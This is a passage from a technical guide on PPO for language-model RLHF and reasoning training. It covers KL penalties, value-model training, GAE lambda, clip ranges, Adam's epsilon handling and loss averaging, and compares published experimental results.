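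The order in the first step matters because PPO-max normalises one score per response before adding the penalty, so every response loses the same constant, whatever its length. The 2019 whitening works on the rewards of individual tokens, where the total effect of subtracting a constant would grow with the length of the response. Zheng and colleagues also advise against combining several kinds of normalisation and clipping, because some of them interfered with each other.

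Training with PPO-max remained stable for 10,000 steps. In human comparisons on English prompts about harmful topics, raters preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5% of the time, and the rest were ties. On ordinary requests for help, the figures were 44% and 30%. These results show that the whole recipe improved on supervised fine-tuning. They don't show how much each part contributed, because the comparisons did not include basic PPO. The evidence for individual details comes mostly from training curves of short runs on part of the data. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on stability more than final quality and had not studied larger models.

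### Training without the KL penalty

Stiennon and colleagues, who worked with learned rewards, used the penalty to keep responses varied and close to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason mostly stops applying when a program checks the answer, because a correct solution remains correct however far the policy has moved. Recent experiments without the penalty come from this setting. Shah and colleagues used $\beta = 0$ as an ordinary baseline in their mathematics runs, and raising $\beta$ in the stable configurations made performance worse.

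Dropping the penalty was riskier when the training data was out of date. Shah and colleagues also trained models asynchronously, so the policy kept learning while older versions of it were still writing responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 versions old. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a lag of 10 versions. Runs without a penalty became unstable, but a very small penalty ($\beta = 0.005$) kept training stable if it used $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss.

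The penalty in these runs was compensating for stale data, which PPO's clip was meant to handle. Other remedies exist. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly replacing the reference model with the current policy closed the gap between training with and without a penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy, so the reference changes as the policy trains.

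## Training the value model and estimating advantages

Once every token has a reward, PPO compares those rewards with the value model's predictions to estimate the advantages. The usual settings for the value model come from work on robots and short texts, and some of them fail when responses are thousands of tokens long.

### Predicting the final reward from every token

In RLHF, most of a response's reward comes at the last token. In one response that Huang and colleagues logged, the reward model's score of 4.50 came at the EOS token and all the other rewards were KL terms. If those terms are small and $\gamma = 1$, the value model has to predict, at every token, the average final score if the policy continues from there. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that average is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer.

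An accurate forecast rises after a good token and falls after a bad one, but the next forecast, averaged over the tokens the policy might choose, equals the current one. Most tokens should hardly change the forecast. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated the chance of success at many points in solutions to competition mathematics problems by having the model finish each partial solution repeatedly. Most reasoning steps had little or no effect on that chance.

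### A separate network or a value head

The 2019 code adds a *value head* to the policy, an extra output layer that uses almost no memory. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network for the value model so that its updates wouldn't damage the policy.

A separate value network roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the extra memory at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, or 16 bytes per parameter, including the optimiser's data. The program also has to run this network on every batch and train it.

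### Starting from zero or from the reward model

According to the Hugging Face post, the 2019 code sets the value head's weights and bias to zero, so its first forecasts are all zero. These forecasts are uninformative but don't drift. With these forecasts and $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token of a 24-token response would still receive 31% of the final score.

Huang and colleagues followed Stiennon and colleagues in starting the value model from the reward model. They write that this can greatly improve the first gradients and reduce the policy's drift during training. However, the reward model has learned to score text only at the EOS token. In the summary from the previous section that ends "leave me alone?", its outputs rise from −4.63 after "leave" to 0.65 at the EOS token. If the value model starts as an exact copy and the KL penalty is zero, the last four tokens have these advantages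 at $\lambda = 0.95$:

| Token | Forecast before it | Forecast after it | $\delta_t$ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| me | −4.63 | −3.93 | 0.70 | 4.91 |
| alone | −3.93 | −1.83 | 2.10 | 4.44 |
| ? | −1.83 | 0.24 | 2.07 | 2.46 |
| EOS | 0.24 | 0.65 (final score) | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Whatever the quality of the tokens, each one appears better than expected, and the earlier ones appear best, because the forecasts rise as the summary nears completion.

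*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained at ByteDance on long mathematical reasoning. The earlier a token came, the higher its advantage tended to be. Responses soon became much shorter, and accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule-based check of the final answer, which did not favour short responses, so the researchers blamed the advantages.

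They don't fully explain how inflated early advantages shorten responses. Possibly, at $\lambda = 0.95$, a token that continues the text gets credit for the upward drift over roughly the next 20 tokens, while an EOS token in the same place gets credit for the whole remaining rise at once. If the summary above had stopped after "leave" and still scored 0.65, its EOS token would have had an advantage of 5.28 instead of 0.41. Summaries of about 50 tokens limit this effect, which may be why the same starting point did no obvious harm in Huang and colleagues' work.

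### Training the value model before the policy

Yuan and colleagues propose *value pre-training* as a remedy. They freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the value model on the actual final rewards. They start PPO only when the value model has converged. With this change, response length no longer collapsed. Zheng and colleagues' PPO-max recipe had already included a similar step in 2023.

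During pre-training, the value loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the model first learns the right range of values and later which tokens matter. They tested three lengths of pre-training, each followed by 100 steps of PPO, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students.

| Steps of value pre-training | AIME problems solved on one attempt |
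|---|---|
| 50 | 20.6% |
| 100 | 30.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% |

They attribute the drop after 100 steps to possible overfitting. It could also be chance, since they report no repeated runs and each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

### Clipping the value loss

Huang and colleagues and Kazemnejad and colleagues all set the value-clipping threshold to 0.2. This threshold is the largest useful change in the value model's prediction per batch. Unlike the policy's clip range, which is a ratio, it is in units of reward, so its strength depends on the reward's scale. It is a fifth of the full range for Kazemnejad and colleagues' rewards of 0 and 1, but about a tenth of a standard deviation for Huang and colleagues' largest reward model.

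Value clipping can also delay the correction of a poor initial prediction. If the value model predicts −4.63 for a response whose final score is 0.65, the prediction is 5.28 too low, and correcting it by 0.2 per batch would take 27 batches. That delay hardly matters in a run of 2,000 batches, but it could matter in long reasoning tasks, where the collapse comes right at the start of training.

The evidence gives little reason to use value clipping. It didn't help on simulated robots, and Ahmadian and colleagues turned off both value and policy clipping with no meaningful loss of reward. The algorithm in Yuan and colleagues' paper uses the unclipped squared error.

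### Whitening the advantages

The effect of whitening depends on which tokens supply the mean and standard deviation. The Hugging Face post shows that the 2019 code calculated them separately for each minibatch. Huang and colleagues didn't divide their batches, so one minibatch contained all 512 responses.

Large runs split a batch across several processors. Kazemnejad and colleagues normalise the advantages using the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch. If each processor used only its own share, an average response would get a positive advantage on a processor with mostly bad responses and a negative one on a processor with mostly good responses. The calculation should also leave out padding tokens, whose zeros would distort both statistics.

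Differences in response length also affect whitened advantages. Suppose a batch contains a correct response of 100 tokens, each with an advantage of 0.5, and a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −0.5. The mean over all tokens is −0.41 because most of them belong to the wrong response. After whitening, each token of the correct response has an advantage of 3.16 and each token of the wrong one has −0.32. If both responses had counted equally towards the mean and standard deviation, the values would have been 1 and −1.

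Kazemnejad and colleagues list whitening among the details that worked best for them, but they don't report how much it contributed.

### How lambda changes the advantages

At $\lambda = 1$, every token's advantage includes the full final reward, so a poor value model adds noise but no bias. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the final reward has a weight of only $\lambda^k$ in the advantage of a token $k$ steps before the end.

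| Steps before the end | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.818 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 0.368 |

This fading would do no harm if the value model were perfect, because its predictions would already reflect each token's effect on the final score. But the value model is normally trained on targets calculated with the same $\lambda$, so the final reward also counts for less in the targets for earlier tokens. The reward then influences early tokens only indirectly, as better predictions spread backwards through the text over many updates.

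Yuan and colleagues use two values of $\lambda$, a method they call *decoupled GAE*. They train the value model with $\lambda = 1$ and compute the policy's advantages with a lower $\lambda$, such as 0.95, to reduce noise. They argue that the value model's squared-error loss tolerates noise better than the policy gradient does.

They also claim that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. That is true of the value estimate $V(s_t)$ that PPO subtracts from the return. But when $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes value estimates for later states, and errors in those estimates bias the gradient. Lowering the policy's $\lambda$ is therefore safe only if the value model is fairly accurate.

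### Experiments with different values of lambda

In Ahmadian and colleagues' tests with Llama and Anthropic's dialogue data, described earlier, the reward model's score fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and then 0. They used 2,048 responses per batch, two gradient steps per batch and a KL coefficient of 0.10.

A separate comparison of response quality also favoured the version with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping. According to GPT-4, its responses beat the data set's preferred responses 52.3% of the time, compared with 32.0% for PPO's. But its responses averaged 39.1 tokens and PPO's averaged 16.5, so part of the gap may come from length.

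For mathematics solutions of up to 1,024 tokens, Kazemnejad and colleagues searched values of $\lambda$ between 0.95 and 1 and also found 1 best. Yuan and colleagues studied longer reasoning, with a pre-trained value model whose $\lambda$ was fixed at 1, and found that 1 was not the best value for the policy's $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
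| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The results may be compatible. A standard PPO program uses the same $\lambda$ for the policy and the value model, so lowering it also worsens the value model's targets. Yuan and colleagues lowered it only for the policy. The responses in their experiments were also far longer, which makes the return noisier and noise reduction more useful.

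Still, $\lambda = 1$ can work for long reasoning. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes training with plain PPO, $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 1$, rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Its 32-billion-parameter model outperformed DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which started from the same base model, on AIME 2024 and two other benchmarks after a tenth of the training steps. This shows that a lower $\lambda$ isn't necessary, but not that $\lambda = 1$ is the best setting, because the two projects differed in more than the algorithm.

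### How accurate value models are

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of PPO's value model when training DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They had the policy finish each partial solution 256 times to estimate its true chance of success, then compared that estimate with the value model's prediction. DeepSeekMath 7B is old and small by 2026 standards, but few other experiments have made this comparison.

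Even late in training, the value model's predictions were within 0.05 of the true chance of reaching a correct answer only 65% of the time. It often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised typical openings and did not generalise to the more varied later steps.

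PPO relies on the value model to distinguish better continuations from worse ones, so another test measured how often the model picked the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, its accuracy was barely above the 20% expected by chance.

Their alternative, VinePPO, drops the value model. At each reasoning step, the policy generates nine extra continuations, and their average reward is used to estimate the chance of success. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. This makes the method look more precise than it is, because nine samples can't produce an estimate within 0.05 of a true chance of 0.5. The high accuracy is possible only because most partial solutions are almost certain to succeed or fail.

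VinePPO beat PPO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of simpler school problems. Its iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model, and about a third with the smaller.

PPO and VinePPO differ in how they compute advantages as well as in how they estimate values, although Kazemnejad and colleagues say that only the value estimates differ. Their PPO runs used $\lambda = 1$, which compares each value estimate with the final reward, while VinePPO compares it with the value estimate one step later. VinePPO's comparison is less noisy, which may account for some of its gain over PPO, but it is unbiased only because VinePPO's value estimates are unbiased.

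Extra sampling also takes a lot of compute for longer responses. If half the solution remains on average, sampling nine continuations per step is equivalent to generating roughly 45 additional full responses for a ten-step solution and 900 for a 200-step solution.

### When a value model is worth its cost

For short responses scored by a reward model, the evidence doesn't favour a value model. On Reddit summaries, Ahmadian and colleagues found a win rate of 70.7% for REINFORCE with a running average of past rewards as its baseline, and 70.4% for a version with a learned value model and $\lambda = 1$. These results are from 2024 and the models are now obsolete, but the responses were so short that there was little need to work out which tokens had earned the reward.

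The strongest evidence for using a value model comes from long mathematical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues combined value pre-training and decoupled GAE into value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) and compared it with GRPO, which has no value model. These runs had a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | AIME problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| PPO with the usual settings | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
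| VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

With the usual settings, PPO did far worse than GRPO, which has no value model. VC-PPO, which adds value pre-training and decoupled GAE to PPO, did better than GRPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%, but the two were nearly equal on science questions (48.8% and 49.4%) and programming problems (12.8% and 12.6%). The VC-PPO paper's headline improvement from 5.6 to 49.0 compares runs with different token limits.

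The contribution of decoupling is also unclear. The row without it has the same AIME and science scores as the run with $\lambda = 1$ for both policy and value model, so the two are probably the same run. If so, the table shows the benefit of lowering the policy's $\lambda$ below 1, but not how pre-training would have worked with $\lambda = 0.95$ for both.

ByteDance researchers kept a value model in *VAPO* (2025). *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) calls it a significant step forward for long reasoning, but lists value model accuracy and adaptive advantage estimation among the problems that need more research.

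A value model therefore seems worth trying for long reasoning tasks with checkable answers, provided there is enough memory and time to pre-train it. The direct evidence that it beats GRPO on such tasks comes from a few runs by one company, mostly evaluated on one mathematics competition.

### Signs of a bad value model in the logs

The usual measure of a value model is its *explained variance*,

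$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(G_t)},$$

where $G_t$ is the reward actually received from token $t$ on. A value of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means that they are no better than a constant, and a negative value means they are worse. (Yuan and colleagues write that pre-training should continue until both the value loss and the explained variance are low. This must be a slip, because a good value model has a high explained variance.)

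A low explained variance is a clear warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that the value model can tell good steps from bad ones. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 even though the value model could barely rank the next steps. For example, suppose the policy solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A value model that only recognises which kind of problem it has been given would have an explained variance of 0.81, even if it couldn't distinguish between steps within a problem.

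The value loss can be misleading when $\lambda$ is below 1, because the targets then include the value model's own predictions. For a 1,000-token response with a final reward of 1, a value model that predicts 0 everywhere has an average squared error of only 0.01 against the targets at $\lambda = 0.95$, but an error of 1 against the actual reward. Logging the error against the actual reward avoids this problem.

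The main symptom in Yuan and colleagues' failed runs was a sudden fall in response length at the start of training, along with falling accuracy on held-out problems. Plotting the average advantage by token position is a more direct check. If early tokens have consistently higher advantages than late ones, the value model's forecasts are probably drifting, and it needs more training before the policy changes. To test whether the value model distinguishes good steps from bad ones, one can have the policy finish a few hundred partial responses several times each, then compare the average reward for each partial response with its forecast.

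## Setting the clip range, batches and optimiser

How far PPO moves the policy on one batch depends on the number of gradient steps, the size of each step and the clip range. These settings interact. The choice of clip range can also matter a great deal for long reasoning even when it hardly matters for short summaries.

### Batches, minibatches, micro-batches and epochs

A *batch* is the set of responses that the sampling policy generates before training on them begins. The program divides the batch into *minibatches* and takes one optimiser step on each. An *epoch* is one pass over the whole batch. If a minibatch doesn't fit in memory, the program splits it into *micro-batches*, computes a gradient for each, and sums the gradients before taking the step. This split shouldn't change the result, provided the program averages the loss correctly.

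Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face used these settings to summarise Reddit posts:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Responses in the whole run | 1,000,000 |
| Responses per batch | 512 |
| Minibatches per batch | 1 |
| Epochs per batch | 4 |
| Optimiser steps per batch | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Optimiser steps in the whole run | about 7,800 |

With four minibatches of 128 responses, the same million responses would give 31,250 steps. The number of responses alone is therefore a poor measure of how much training a policy has had.

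"Epoch" can also mean a pass over the full set of prompts. Huang and colleagues use it this way when they give the length of their run as about 8.56 epochs over 116,722 prompts. The policy generates a new response to each prompt eight or nine times during the run, and trains on each response four times.

The 2023 Hugging Face post illustrates the nesting with a batch of eight responses, split into two minibatches of four, each of which is split into two micro-batches of two. The program shuffles the batch before every epoch, so the minibatches contain different mixes of responses each time. Four epochs take eight optimiser steps. OpenAI's 2019 code had no micro-batches and instead split each batch across eight GPUs. It ran out of memory on eight 16 GB V100s and needed the 32 GB version.

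### How reusing a batch moves the probability ratio

Every step after the first trains on text from a slightly older policy. Suppose that each optimiser step raises one token's log-probability by 0.06:

| Moment | Probability ratio |
|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 1.000 |
| Before step 2 | 1.062 |
| Before step 3 | 1.127 |
| Before step 4 | 1.197 |
| After step 4 | 1.271 |

With four steps per batch and a clip range of 0.2, the clip never acts on this token, because the ratio leaves the range only after the last step. With 16 steps, the token would stop contributing to the gradient at the fifth step if its advantage were positive. Splitting a batch into more minibatches can therefore make the clip range matter more, even if its value stays the same.

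Most tokens' probability ratios move less than this. In the Hugging Face measurements of OpenAI's code, the ratios averaged 1.005 two epochs into training, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Ratios as far from 1 as 0.74 and 1.23 were rare.

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates from the same number of responses. A later section covers an experiment on batch size.

### Clipping in ordinary RLHF

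Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLHF could do without the clip, though in their runs the clip could only affect the second of two gradient steps per batch. With $\lambda = 1$, they also removed the probability ratio, which left a plain policy gradient with a value model. The reward stayed the same or rose slightly, so PPO didn't need to correct for old data in this setting.

Zheng and colleagues tested several clip ranges and likewise found little difference. A clip range of 0.2 is a reasonable default, and probably not worth much tuning, when responses are short, the reward model is learned and each batch is used for only a few small steps. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their responses were much shorter than those in current reasoning training.

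### Why a ratio is a crude limit

The clip limits the relative change in a token's probability, so its strictness in absolute terms depends on how common the token was. Consider a clip range of 0.2 and two tokens, a rare one with a positive advantage and a common one with a negative advantage:

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Does the clip act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
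| Rare | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Common | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.18 | No, just inside the range |

The common token's probability changes by 180 times as much as the rare token's, yet the clip applies only to the rare token. The upper limit can't affect a token that starts at 0.9, because its probability can't exceed 1 and so its ratio can't exceed 1.11.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to what the ratio measures. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At a given position in the text, it equals

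$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi_\theta(a|s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s_t)\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho_t - 1|\,\big].$$

If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.72 and 0.28, the distance is 0.18. The average on the right gives the same answer because $|\rho_t - 1|$ is 0.2 for the common token and 1.8 for the rare one, so half the weighted average is $\tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1.8) = 0.18$. PPO checks $|\rho_t - 1|$ only for the sampled token instead of computing this average. Here, that value is 0.2 nine times out of ten and 1.8 otherwise.

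Qi and colleagues also show why the length of a response matters. Since TRPO's guarantee doesn't cover $\gamma = 1$, they derive one for responses of at most $T$ tokens. The change in expected reward is at least the estimate from old data minus

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any position. With $\xi = 1$ and $D_{\max} = 0.001$, this penalty is 0.005 for 50 tokens and 2.0 for 1,000 tokens. It is a worst case, and a second bound in the paper grows more slowly with length, but both allow less drift per token in a long response than in a short one.

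### Three replacements for the symmetric clip

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps the ratio but clips it to an asymmetric range, typically 0.8 to 1.28. This rule is known as *clip-higher*. It lets a rewarded token with an old probability of 0.01 reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before its gradient disappears.

The purpose is to preserve *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible tokens. When entropy collapses, the policy writes nearly the same answer every time and stops finding better ones. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives how one update affects entropy. If the update raises a single token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, entropy rises when the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the current entropy, and falls when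 it is above. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $H$ is 0.325 and the threshold is 0.72, so rewarding the common token lowers entropy and rewarding the rare one raises it.

The clip mostly affects low-probability tokens. According to DAPO statistics that Wang and colleagues cite, clipped tokens typically have a probability of at most about 0.15. The upper limit therefore mainly blocks updates that would raise entropy, and clip-higher allows more of them.

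GSPO, another 2025 method, replaces the ratios of single tokens with one ratio for the whole response,

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and the clip keeps or drops the response as a unit. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, $s$ is only 1.0007. If every token becomes 1% more probable, $s$ is 1.01, although the response as a whole is now about 21,000 times as probable. GSPO thus largely ignores isolated jumps and responds to consistent drift, and it needs a far narrower range than 0.2 to have any effect. Its developers at Alibaba reported that it stabilised the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

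Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, limits an estimate of the divergence itself. Its simplest version blocks an update if the sampled token's old and new probabilities differ by more than a threshold $\delta$ and, as in PPO, the update would push the policy further from the old one. With $\delta = 0.1$, the rare token in the table above would keep its gradient and the common token would lose it. This version misses probability that moves among the other tokens, but one that also tracks the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same, so the simple check seems to be enough.

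### Evidence from long reasoning

Qi and colleagues tested whether training needs such a limit when learning rates are very small, around $10^{-6}$. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems. The initial model could solve every problem at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods with no limit on policy changes, including CISPO, eventually collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score.

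They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates to tokens that had a negative advantage and had already lost at least 0.5 in probability. A looser threshold of 0.8 failed. The harmful updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total.

A low clipped fraction is therefore not enough to show that removing the clip is safe. Ahmadian and colleagues' runs without clipping show that it was safe in their own settings, but their experiments differed from Qi and colleagues' in several ways, including response length. Some of the drift in Qi and colleagues' runs also came from numerical differences between the software that generated the text and the software that trained on it, which the next section covers.

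Qi and colleagues also tested which clip limit slows learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base using GRPO with a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28, then removed one or both limits for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1.

| Limit removed for rare tokens | Effect |
|---|---|
| Upper only | Entropy stayed high, but learning was hardly faster |
| Lower only | Much faster learning at first, then a decline as entropy collapsed |
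| Both | Fast and stable learning |

The entropy results fit Wang and colleagues' analysis. Removing the upper limit lets through rewards for rare tokens, which raise entropy, and removing the lower limit lets through penalties for rare tokens, which reduce it. The learning-speed results support clip-higher less, because removing the upper limit alone brought little improvement.

In larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached better results than GRPO with clip-higher. In two RLHF experiments, with Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it also raised scores from a learned reward model faster and further than GRPO did. The type of limit may therefore matter in RLHF too, although a higher reward-model score can come from over-optimisation. All these comparisons come from the team that proposed DPPO, so independent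 tests would considerably strengthen the case.

### Two versions of Adam

The optimiser turns a gradient into a change in the weights. PPO implementations usually use Adam, which keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v_t$ of the squared gradient. Adam divides $m_t$ by $\sqrt{v_t}$, which gives every weight a step of similar size, and adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

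Both averages start at zero and are too small early in training, so Adam corrects them. PyTorch, the library behind most current programs, computes

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $t$ counts the steps, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ gives

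$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

TensorFlow, which OpenAI used in 2019, has the same formula except that the last term is plain $\varepsilon$. PyTorch in effect multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, this factor is 0.032 at the first step, 0.31 after 100 steps and 0.80 after 1,000. PyTorch's effective constant therefore starts about 30 times smaller, and no single value of $\varepsilon$ in PyTorch reproduces TensorFlow's behaviour throughout a run.

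The effect depends on the size of the gradient. For a weight with gradient $g$, the first step has size $\alpha|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ in PyTorch and $\alpha|g|/(|g|+31.6\,\varepsilon)$ in TensorFlow. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, this gives:

| Gradient | First step in PyTorch | First step in TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.99 α | 0.76 α |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.50 α | 0.03 α |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.0099 α | 0.0003 α |

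Large gradients lead to similar steps, but for small ones PyTorch's first step is up to 30 times as large.

To measure the effect on PPO, the Hugging Face team saved the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code and trained on exactly the same data in PyTorch. They did this once with PyTorch's Adam and once with their own version of TensorFlow's formula. These are the results over the first two epochs:

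| Measurement | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | TensorFlow formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the sampling policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Fraction of tokens clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far, measured by KL divergence. Changing only the formula removed nearly all of the difference, which is convincing evidence that the handling of $\varepsilon$ caused it.

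The effect on the finished model varied with its size. With the smallest GPT-2 model, both versions performed about equally well. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused much larger early spikes in the KL divergence from the reference model. In one run the divergence reached 17.5, although the target was 6. The post does not explain why the larger model was more sensitive. Its individual gradients may have been smaller, and the two formulas differ most for small gradients.

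The two formulas still matter to anyone who copies $\varepsilon$ from an older TensorFlow project, even though GPT-2 models are long obsolete. Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first few hundred steps would also shrink the early updates, although the post doesn't test this.

### The learning rate

Because Adam rescales gradients, the learning rate roughly sets the largest change one step makes to a weight. Huang and colleagues started at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and lowered the rate linearly. If it reached zero after 7,800 steps, a weight that moved in the same direction by the full learning rate at every step would change by only about 0.012 in total. They used the same starting rate for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO at all three model sizes, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had searched for a separate rate for each stage.

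Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, compared learning rates for PPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A rate of $10^{-6}$ gave slow, steady improvement on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. A larger rate gave higher accuracy sooner, but the accuracy fluctuated more and entropy fell faster. Lian recommends the smaller rate for stability, but one small model is too little evidence for a general recommendation. The choice depends on whether someone can save and test the model often enough to pick a good version from an unstable run.

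Entropy falls faster at higher learning rates, but an entropy bonus may not be a good remedy. In Lian's PPO runs, the bonus increased the clipped fraction and the KL divergence, and lowered accuracy over 520 training steps.

The learning rate and the number of steps per batch should be tuned together, because doubling either can move the policy roughly twice as far before new data arrive. In Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments, training worked without the clip only at a much lower learning rate, and the same trade-off probably applies to language models. A sudden rise in the clipped fraction or in the KL divergence from the sampling policy is a sign that the steps are too large or too many.

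### Averaging the loss over tokens or responses

The program has to combine the losses of all the tokens in a minibatch into one number, and the way it does so determines how much each token counts. GRPO's original formula averages over the tokens in each response and then over the responses. DAPO, like standard PPO, averages over all tokens at once. For a minibatch with one response of 10 tokens and another of 1,000, the weights are:

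| Method | Each token, short response | Each token, long response | Short response in total | Long response in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average per response | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 50% | 50% |
| Average per token | 0.00099 | 0.00099 | 1% | 99% |

If one response is 100 times as long as another, averaging the loss per response gives each token of the short response 100 times as much weight as each token of the long one. Averaging per token weights all tokens equally, but the long response then supplies nearly the whole gradient.

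Averaging per response creates a length bias that depends on whether the responses are good or bad. If two responses are both correct, the shorter one gets a much stronger push per token, which favours brevity. If both are wrong, the longer one gets a much weaker penalty per token, so the policy has less reason to avoid long mistakes. The 2025 paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, a correction to GRPO, identified this bias as a cause of growing response length, especially in wrong answers. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed constant instead of the response length, so a token's weight depends neither on the length of its own response nor on the lengths of the others in the minibatch.

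Lian reports the opposite, with GRPO producing shorter responses than DAPO, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Some of GRPO's answers contained no reasoning but still earned the reward. The two findings are compatible if correct answers had more influence on the updates in Lian's runs and wrong answers had more in the runs where length grew. But DAPO also changes the clip range and drops the KL penalty, so the way it averages the loss may not account for the whole difference. DAPO's longer responses weren't always more accurate.

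Splitting a minibatch into micro-batches can accidentally change how the loss is averaged. Suppose the program puts the two responses in separate micro-batches, averages the loss over the tokens in each, and then averages the two results. The combined loss is then an average per response, and each of the short response's tokens again counts 100 times as much as each of the long one's. To avoid this, the program should add up the token losses across all micro-batches and divide by the number of response tokens in the whole minibatch. The error is small for summaries of similar length, but can be large when some responses are a few words long and others run to thousands of tokens.

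## Keeping sampling and training probabilities consistent

Before the first gradient step on a batch, every probability ratio should equal 1. If any ratio differs, PPO corrects for a policy change that never happened, and clipping can zero some tokens' gradients even on that first step.

The software that generates the text can record the old log-probabilities, or the training code can recompute them from the finished text. Recomputed values give a ratio of 1 almost automatically, because the same code computes both the numerator and the denominator, but they can still be wrong if the text came from a different distribution. The training code must therefore give each token the probability with which the policy actually sampled it.

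### Dropout, temperature and padding

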